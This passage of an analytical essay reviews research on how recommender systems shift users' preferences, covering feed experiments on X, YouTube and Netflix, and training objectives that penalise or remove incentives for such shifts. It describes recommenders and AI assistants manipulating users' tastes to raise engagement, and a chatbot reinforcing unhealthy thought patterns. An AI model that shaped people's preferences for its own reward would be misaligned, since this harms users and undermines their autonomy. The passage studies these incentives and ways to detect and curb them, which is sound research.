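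The people in the two groups may also have differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was the default on X, so everyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and similar characteristics did not explain the asymmetry, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

Experiments in which people leave a platform avoid the problem of followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance. These experiments use the no-platform baseline, so they measure more than the recommender's influence.

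The X experiment found no effect on hostility between the parties, but such hostility may still depend on what people see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a 10-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then moved these posts up or down in people's feeds. This changed feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. In the equation, an induced shift of zero can mean that b is zero or that the two feeds are equally political. An experiment that compares two existing feeds can't separate these explanations unless it also measures what the feeds contain, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

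Both experiments on X measured attitudes rather than preferences for content. Gauthier and colleagues also observed whom people followed, but those choices depended partly on which accounts the feed had shown them.

### Slow changes and quick ones

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants in total, on a video site that resembled YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). They used real videos and altered YouTube's actual recommendations to make them politically balanced or slanted, as described in an earlier manuscript led by Liu. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's opinions. But participants watched for an average of just 23 minutes before the researchers surveyed their views, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a University of Pennsylvania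 article about the research.

A short experiment can't distinguish a weak influence from a slow one. Suppose both pulls in the numerical example were a tenth as strong (a = 0.005 and b = 0.010). The long-run induced shift would still be 0.333, but the shift after five steps would be only 0.024. A user who responds quickly but weakly (a = 0.137 and b = 0.013) would also shift by 0.024 after five steps, but their long-run shift would be 0.044. Measuring the shift several times could help, because it levels off in the quick case and keeps growing at almost the same rate in the slow case, but the difference might be too small to detect in the first few steps.

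Seven weeks may also be too short to measure some outcomes. In its summary of the X study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. Holzleitner (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, found that adding personalisation to the mobile app of the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten increased engagement. Holzleitner says it would take much longer to measure the effect on how many customers leave. Such a study would still measure readers' behaviour rather than their tastes.

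Other changes may appear within half an hour. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption, built into many recommendation algorithms, that a person's average enjoyment of a type of item stays the same however often she sees it. They recruited 316 people online to read 50 comics from five series and rate each comic from 1 to 9.

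For the main test, 40 people read one comic from each series in turn, and 38 read ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if preferences were fixed, their average ratings should have differed only by chance. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when the series alternated.

| Series | Everyone | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
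|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |

The differences across all participants were statistically significant for the two political series and the family series. For the office series, alternating seems to have made hardly any difference on average, but only because two opposite effects cancelled out.

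Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring u_t, because both groups directly rated the same items. But only 33 daily readers took part in the comparison, and the differences have the same sign in all five series, so one group may have contained more generous raters. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because Leqi and colleagues resampled individual ratings even though each person gave ten per series.

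The researchers chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them beforehand, so tastes in music or politics might change less. The session was also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Someone who is bored after ten political comics in a row may enjoy them again the next day. If so, her natural trajectory over a year would hardly change.

### Bots that follow recommendations

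*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts instead of recruiting participants. The bots were based on the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right content to varying degrees. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed recommendations, for example by always playing the first video in the sidebar.

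On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had, and the gap was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. The researchers conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it.

This comparison doesn't provide a natural trajectory, because the bots replace the user's choices but still use the same recommender. To get a natural trajectory, we would need to observe the same user with a different recommender. The user's recorded path also comes from YouTube, so it may already include years of the recommender's influence.

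For example, suppose recommendations have raised the far-right share of a person's viewing from 10 to 30 percent over several years, and 20 percent of her current recommendations are far-right. A bot that follows those recommendations will have a far-right share 10 percentage points below hers. The recommender will therefore seem to moderate her viewing, even though her share would be 20 points lower without it. Comparing her with the bot can't show this because the comparison takes her current preferences as given.

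Bots can still help researchers describe the deployed policy. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots with a far-right viewing history switch to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but stayed on the homepage longer. Researchers need this kind of information to simulate a rollout of the deployed policy, because a simulated user whose tastes change should also start to receive different slates.

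### Predicting an arm that the model hasn't seen

An experiment covers only the feeds and the period that the researchers chose. A learned model can make predictions for other feeds and longer periods, and a neutral arm provides a strong test of whether those predictions are trustworthy. The researchers would train the model on the deployed arm only, then record its prediction of how preferences will develop in the neutral arm before looking at that arm's results. The model could also use everyone's logs from before the assignment, since all users had the deployed feed then.

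This test can detect errors that held-out logs from the deployed feed can't. In the section on logs, a model with b = 0.10 and a model with b = 0 fitted the constant 80 percent feed equally well. For new users on the neutral feed, the first predicts an interest in politics of 0.319 after five steps, and the second predicts 0.504. Suppose each user in the neutral arm then chooses one video from the same test slate and picks politics with a probability equal to her interest in it. With 500 users, the standard error of the share who pick politics would be about 0.02, so the researchers could easily tell which model was wrong.

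The model also has to predict more accurately than the simple assumption that the neutral arm will develop exactly like the deployed one. In this example, the true difference between the arms is 0.185, and a model that predicts 0.40 for the neutral arm accounts for about 56 percent of it. The researchers should make the same comparison for separate groups of users and for the spread of preferences, because errors about different people can cancel in the average.

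*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) applies a related test to viewing on Netflix. The researchers used incidental variation in the recommendations to estimate a model of what people choose to watch. To check whether the model had captured the causal effect of recommendations, they ran a separate five-week experiment with eight arms of about a million users each. Users in each arm saw more of one category, such as television series, and less of everything else, so the researchers could directly measure which titles people switched to or from.

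However, the recommendations changed only about as much as they do in Netflix's routine tests, so a model could predict the effects of those changes well and still predict poorly for a random feed. The results also cover what people watched, not how much they liked it.

The tests by Meshi and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues have a similar structure, but the first covered only short shopping sessions and the second only simulated users.

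Random exposure within a normal feed, as in KuaiRand's lists with one random video, allows a weaker test. If the random videos always come from the same pool, they can be used to measure a user's taste repeatedly. If she becomes more likely to watch the political ones, a more political pool can't be the reason. Researchers could then test whether a model trained on the rest of her feed predicts this change. But the deployed recommender still chooses the other videos, so the data show how her tastes develop under that recommender rather than on a neutral feed.

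Even a model that passes the full test might be wrong about longer periods, for example if it leaves out habits that form slowly. The test also compares groups, so it can't confirm the model's predictions for any individual user.

### The price of a neutral arm

People assigned to a neutral recommender get a worse service. TipTop users given a random feed spent about two and a half hours less on the app in the first month, and those whose feeds had been the most toxic viewed 23 percent fewer posts. In Kalra's survey, treated users with a strong interest in toxic posts also reported spending more time on other platforms. The experiment therefore measures the effect of offering people a random feed, but doesn't show what would happen if they kept watching as much as before.

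The financial cost depends on how many users get the random feed. Kalra estimates that TipTop would lose about 4 million rupees in advertising revenue in the first month if every user got it. By the same calculation, giving it to 1 percent of users would cost about 40,000 rupees, or less than $500. TipTop's advertising is very cheap, at 0.55 rupees per thousand views, and the estimate doesn't include later losses from people who leave for good. A platform that earns more per view would lose more, but it could also give the random feed to a smaller share of its users.

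A small percentage of a large platform's users is usually enough for a precise average. If many more users stay on the deployed feed, a neutral arm of about 550 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, roughly the effect on attitudes in the X experiment. Detecting a shift of 0.02 would take about 20,000 people. A platform can easily get logged behaviour from that many users, but survey responses are harder to get. About 40 percent of users responded to Kalra's telephone surveys, and at that rate a platform would have to contact nearly 1,400 people to hear from 550. When the neutral arm is small, the deployed recommender also still influences users' friends and the platform's creators, so the experiment measures only the effect of a person's own feed.

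Platforms can avoid most of the downside of removing a recommender by withholding updates to it instead. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a 60-day Netflix experiment with 8,559,252 subscribers in which the comparison group kept the pre-experiment version of the recommender, so they missed only two months of improvements. But the experiment can't show how Netflix's recommender as a whole has changed people's tastes, because its baseline was that earlier version and it recorded recommendations and viewing, not tastes themselves.

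Researchers can also run experiments without a platform's cooperation, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, but with less control. About 85 percent of their participants said they had stayed on their assigned feed most or all of the time. Among those who let the researchers check with the browser extension, the figure was 89 percent. People who switch back make the groups more alike, so the measured shift will usually be too small.

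A partly random feed is another compromise. Kalra notes that TipTop already includes a small proportion of random posts to learn what people like. In her simulations, when up to 60 percent of the feed is random, toxic sharing by the heaviest sharers falls mainly because they share a smaller proportion of toxic posts. When at least 80 percent is random, it falls mainly because they use the platform less. If real users behave this way, a half-random feed would keep more of them watching than a mostly random one.

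The researchers would then have to extrapolate from the half-random feed to a fully random one. In the numerical example, an equal mix of the deployed and neutral feeds would be 55 percent political and bring the user's interest to 0.500. That is 0.167 lower than under the deployed feed, and doubling the difference gives the correct induced shift of 0.333. But this works only because the equation is linear. If people lose interest in politics only when it almost disappears from their feeds, the half-random arm would show no effect, and the estimated shift would be zero.

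## How is the baseline used, and should a system be held to it?

A platform with an estimate of the natural trajectory of users' preferences can use it in three ways. It can flag a recommender for review when preferences end up far from that trajectory. It can penalise the recommender for these deviations during training. It can judge the recommender's results by the preferences users would have had, instead of the ones they have now.

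A flag requires the least information, because it needs only the average difference between two groups, which an experiment with a neutral arm can provide. A penalty requires an estimate at every step of training. For real platforms, Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose training the recommender on a learned model of users and repeatedly estimating what each simulated user's preferences would be by that point if she had seen random slates from the start. An experiment can't supply these estimates, so the penalty depends on the user model.

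Judging results by natural preferences changes what counts as success. In the numerical example, the user's interest in politics settles at two thirds on the deployed feed and one third on the neutral one. Assume that the value of a political video to her equals her interest in politics, the value of any other video is one minus that interest, and she picks politics with a probability equal to her interest. The average value of what she watches on the deployed feed is then 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3, or about 0.56, and it is the same on the neutral feed. The two feeds are therefore equally good when each is judged by the preferences she has while using it.

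The deployed feed scores only 0.44 by her natural preferences, less than the neutral feed. The scores are reversed if we use the preferences she develops on the deployed feed. Each feed scores higher than the other by the preferences it produces, so anyone who uses natural preferences as the standard has to explain why they should take priority.

### Training with a penalty

Let E be the total value of the items a user chooses according to her current preferences, I their value according to her initial preferences, and N their value according to her natural preferences. The distance measure from the section on interaction logs is then E − I for one baseline and E − N for the other. Carroll and colleagues subtract both from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂:

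E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁I + ν₂N

In their experiments they give E, I and N equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. A stronger penalty isn't always safer. If the two weights add up to 1, the user's current preferences no longer count at all, and if they add up to more, the recommender does better by showing her things she currently dislikes. (The published pseudocode adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward shifts and is presumably a slip.)

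Carroll and colleagues describe the mixture as a way to allow for uncertainty about how to penalise preference shifts. A recommender that only minimised the distance from users' initial preferences could work to keep those preferences fixed, which they want to avoid.

The table shows their oracle results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The numbers are average totals over 1,000 simulated trajectories, and small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

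| Recommender | Current preferences (E) | Initial preferences (I) | Natural preferences (N) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One click ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty lowers the long-run policy's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raises its value according to natural preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. The recommender couldn't achieve this by copying the random policy, because it had only six slates to choose from, each concentrated on a different type of content.

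Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is 30 percent. The penalised long-run policy gets less engagement than the unpenalised policy that looks one click ahead. A company that earns money from engagement would probably not accept this loss without outside pressure.

Carroll and colleagues compare policies by the sum because they consider it a better stand-in for what users truly value than any single column. But the penalised policies were trained to maximise that sum, so their high scores show that the training worked and aren't independent evidence that users are better off. To get that evidence, the researchers would need to measure something outside the objective, such as whether people are glad months later about how their tastes have changed.

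The penalty also worked when the recommender trained on the learned user model. The resulting policy had a true sum of 15.52, almost as high as the 16.05 in the table, while a policy trained on the same model without a penalty had 3.36. The model badly underestimated the largest shifts, but a penalised policy stays closer to the natural path, where the model may be more accurate. For this policy, the networks estimated the value according to natural preferences at 4.41, and the true value was 4.43.

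### Giving no credit for changed preferences

A penalty discourages preference shifts whether or not the recommender gains anything from them. Farquhar and colleagues aim more narrowly to remove the recommender's incentive to change preferences, without requiring that preferences stay the same.

A *path-specific objective* credits an action only for effects on the reward that don't pass through the user's preferences. For each possible slate of recommendations, the designer simulates the effects on everything except her preferences, such as whether she comes back tomorrow, and calculates the expected clicks as if her preferences had developed under a default policy. A slate gets no credit for extra clicks it would earn only by making her more interested in politics.

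Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. A shortcut gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the shortcut. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still blocking the shortcut, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the shortcut.

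A recommender with this objective would likewise respond to a user's new interest in politics, whether she developed it after an election or the recommender's own earlier slates had caused it by accident.

### Why experiments can't measure the path-specific effect

Suppose the recommender can show a user video A or a default video B today, and which one she sees affects whether she returns tomorrow. Returning lets her click on more videos, but it also exposes her to more content, which can change her tastes. A should get credit for the additional clicks but not for the change in her tastes.

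In an experiment, half of the users shown video A return, and so do half of those shown video B. The users who return after B come to like politics, and the others don't. Tomorrow's slate is political, and only users who return and like politics will click. To calculate the path-specific value of A, we need the share of users who would return after A and would also have come to like politics after B. Here, those are the users who would return whichever video they saw.

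The share is 50 percent if the same people return in both cases, and zero if A and B bring back entirely different people. We can't tell from the experiment which is true, because nobody sees both A and B as their first video that day.

Farquhar and colleagues derive this limit from a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. The problem arises when the action influences something, here the return visit, that affects the reward both directly and through preferences. It doesn't arise for effects over a single step, but over several steps the analyst needs a further assumption, such as that returning after A is independent of returning after B, which would give 25 percent. In a simulation, the analyst can run the same simulated user twice, but the answer then depends on how the simulator represents people.

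The recommender has no incentive to change the user as long as the default preferences in the calculation don't depend on its action. This holds even if the estimate of those preferences is inaccurate, though the recommendations may be worse.

### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in the simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article described earlier. A population of recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best ones replaced the worst. Users who got good recommendations became more active. The selection process favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. To remove that advantage, the researchers calculated the selection scores using baseline preferences instead of users' actual ones.

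This slowed the drift in users' preferences and left the recommendations about as accurate as before. User loyalty also changed about as much as before. The researchers intended this because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

But the drift didn't stop, since in this simulation even a random policy caused some. An accurate recommender caused more because it showed people the same topics more often. An earlier technique, which keeps moving recommenders to different groups of users, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommendations more accurate.

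Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do so harmfully. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But they note that this could fail, for instance if the content that someone with a certain worldview finds most interesting is also most likely to radicalise them.

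The experiments on X and TipTop in the previous section support different answers to this question, and neither shows whether the platform's training rewarded changes in political attitudes.

### The man who wanted to be a poet

Both methods treat departures from the baseline as something to avoid or at least not to reward. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues examines whether natural preferences deserve this role. It compares eight possible objectives for a system that can change people, and in one of them, the *natural shifts* objective, natural preferences are the only standard:

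Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here s_t is the state of the world rather than a slate, and a_t is the system's action. The formula scores each step by averaging over the reward functions R_θ the person might have had by then if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probability. Unlike an objective based on initial preferences, it accounts for the ways people would have changed anyway, but it leaves out helping them develop beyond that.

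It can also reward the influence it is supposed to prevent. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate being a poet if he became one.

Without the assistant, Derek would never become a poet, so his natural preferences still include the ambition to be one. By those preferences, the best thing the assistant can do is keep encouraging him. Derek then becomes a poet and, by his new preferences, every step of his life is worth −10. The objective does not count this, because he would not have had those preferences without the assistant.

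One could reply that Derek's ambition should count even if it makes him miserable, since he accepted that risk from the start. Carroll and colleagues think it seems wrong to keep someone unhappy only to satisfy a goal he no longer has. Knowing Derek's natural preferences doesn't resolve the disagreement.

The clickbait example from the first section has the same problem. The user's natural preferences are those she had before clickbait made her distrust her recommendations, so the objective keeps rewarding clickbait long after she becomes disillusioned.

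The penalised objective from 2022 is less vulnerable because it also counts current preferences, but it can still fail. Suppose Derek's original self would value each step as a poet at 8, and doing nothing is worth 0 by any standard. His initial and natural preferences each contribute 8 and his current ones −10, so the sum is 6 per step, and under this objective the assistant should still push him into poetry.

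### Staying on the natural path

A designer can rule out such cases by requiring that preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. The *constrained* objective in the 2024 paper maximises how well people's current preferences are satisfied, but allows only policies that leave the probability of every preference path unchanged.

The assistant must then leave Derek alone. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy. The numerical example from the first section shows why the constraint is so restrictive. The user's interest responds to the political share of her feed at every step, so it stays on the random-slate path only if that share is always 30 percent. The recommender can still choose among political videos, but only if this choice doesn't affect her preferences.

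A looser constraint would allow some deviation. Kanwal and Tran regard influence as natural and unavoidable, but want to limit how much a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. If a platform allowed a long-run shift of up to 0.05 in either direction, the feed in the example could be between 22.5 and 37.5 percent political. However, someone has to choose the limit, and it applies equally to changes the user would welcome and ones she would regret.

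Carroll and colleagues also propose using the baseline as a minimum standard for outcomes. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Such a policy may still change the person's preferences. Among these policies, the system picks one that no alternative improves on under some of those sets of preferences without being worse under others.

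If the neutral feed counts as doing nothing, the deployed feed in the example fails this test, because it scores 0.44 under the user's natural preferences and the neutral feed scores 0.56. Doing nothing always passes the test and is often the only policy that does. Kanwal and Tran object that applying the test would probably mean doing nothing in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too conservative, but suggest that if no other policy passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

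### When change is the purpose

People use some systems because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main benefit may be their influence on users. They imagine a user called Charlie who initially endorses unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot that optimises for his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. Optimising for his natural preferences instead solves this only if he would have questioned the patterns without the chatbot's help.

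We may not be able to tell from a mathematical description of a preference change whether the change is good. In the 2024 paper's conspiracy example, Bob gives the system −100 the first time it exposes him to conspiracy theories. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each further exposure 100, and he returns to his old self if the system stops. A fitness app could produce a similar pattern by persuading a woman to exercise. She hates the first session, loves the later ones and loses her enthusiasm if the app stops reminding her.

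The two cases can have exactly the same numbers, but most people would object to the first and welcome the second. Carroll and colleagues make the same point more generally: influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. A rule based only on rewards and preference paths has to treat both cases alike.

Natural preferences may not deserve special authority either. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want. They also cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how inequality affects people's preferences about work, risk and standing up for themselves. A woman who was told as a girl that science was for boys might never become interested in physics on a neutral feed. Penalising a recommender for prompting that interest would help preserve the effect of her upbringing.

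*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants targeting people's inferred preferences could tie people to outdated values and slow the development of new ones. A baseline of initial preferences carries the same risk. A natural path carries less of it because it includes social change outside the platform. But if new ideas now spread largely through recommenders, a path without recommenders would leave out much social change.

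### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise both the random-slate penalty and the path-specific objective. They find the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising, but argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. They say a recommender also has to learn about users' *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences.

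Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. People also have preferences about what they will like in future. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would move him away from his natural path in a direction he had chosen. People may also care how a change happens, and welcome one that comes from learning but not one that somebody else engineers.

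Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show her what it has inferred about her tastes and let her correct any errors.

Consent of this kind still requires the models in the earlier sections. To tell a user that a series of videos is likely to make her more interested in politics, a platform has to predict her preferences with and without those videos. If its model underestimates the difference by half, she agrees to a smaller change than the one she gets. Slow changes are also hard to ask about, because each video may have a tiny effect that matters only when added to hundreds of others.

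Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could manipulate meta-preferences too. They consider these more stable than ordinary preferences, but how easily a system could change them is an open question. A platform could ask people about their meta-preferences when they join, before it has influenced them, but they may have good reasons to change their minds later.

Kanwal and Tran propose a related test, in which people judge the whole path by the preferences they end up with. On its own, this test has the opposite weakness. Carroll and colleagues warn that rewarding a system for final approval lets it influence people in any way that gets them to approve. Kanwal and Tran combine the test with other constraints, including one that limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.

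People probably also disagree about how much influence they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or wanted AI to be neutral. This finding is about deliberate persuasion rather than preference shifts caused by ranking, and it doesn't show that everyone else would accept being influenced. But it is a reason to ask users how much influence they want instead of choosing one rule for all of them.

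### A reason to investigate

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues say that large deviations from the natural path should be flagged "as warranting more investigation", a more modest claim about the baseline than critics sometimes suggest. They treat natural shifts as one kind of change they have some trust in. They also acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so their method will penalise some harmless policies.

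This answers much of the criticism of flags, but less of the criticism of penalties. If reviewers find that a flagged music recommender has introduced many people to jazz and that they are happy about it, they can leave the recommender alone. A penalty during training prevents the recommender from introducing people to jazz, so nobody finds out whether they would have liked it.

Reviewers need to know why preferences changed as well as by how much. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for people whose moral judgements vary over time. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, an AI system should take the change into account, but in other cases it might be right to ignore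 it. Reviewers can't tell which case applies from the size of an induced shift, but they could look at what people saw, whether it was accurate and whether those people had asked for it.

But flags have no effect if the company is free to ignore them. Carroll and colleagues note that commercial incentives often conflict with users' wellbeing, and acting on a flag can reduce engagement, as when a penalised recommender loses 30 percent of it. It therefore makes sense to place the burden of proof on the platform once a shift exceeds a threshold set in advance. A penalty is easier to defend where users haven't asked to change and mistakes would be serious, as with political content before an election. It is harder to defend for a language course or a therapy app, where a shift of zero would mean the product had failed.

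A small shift from the baseline doesn't prove that a recommender is harmless, either. If Charlie would have kept his unhealthy thought patterns without the chatbot, a chatbot that encourages them causes no shift and wouldn't be flagged. To find such cases, reviewers would need other evidence, such as complaints or surveys of how users are doing.
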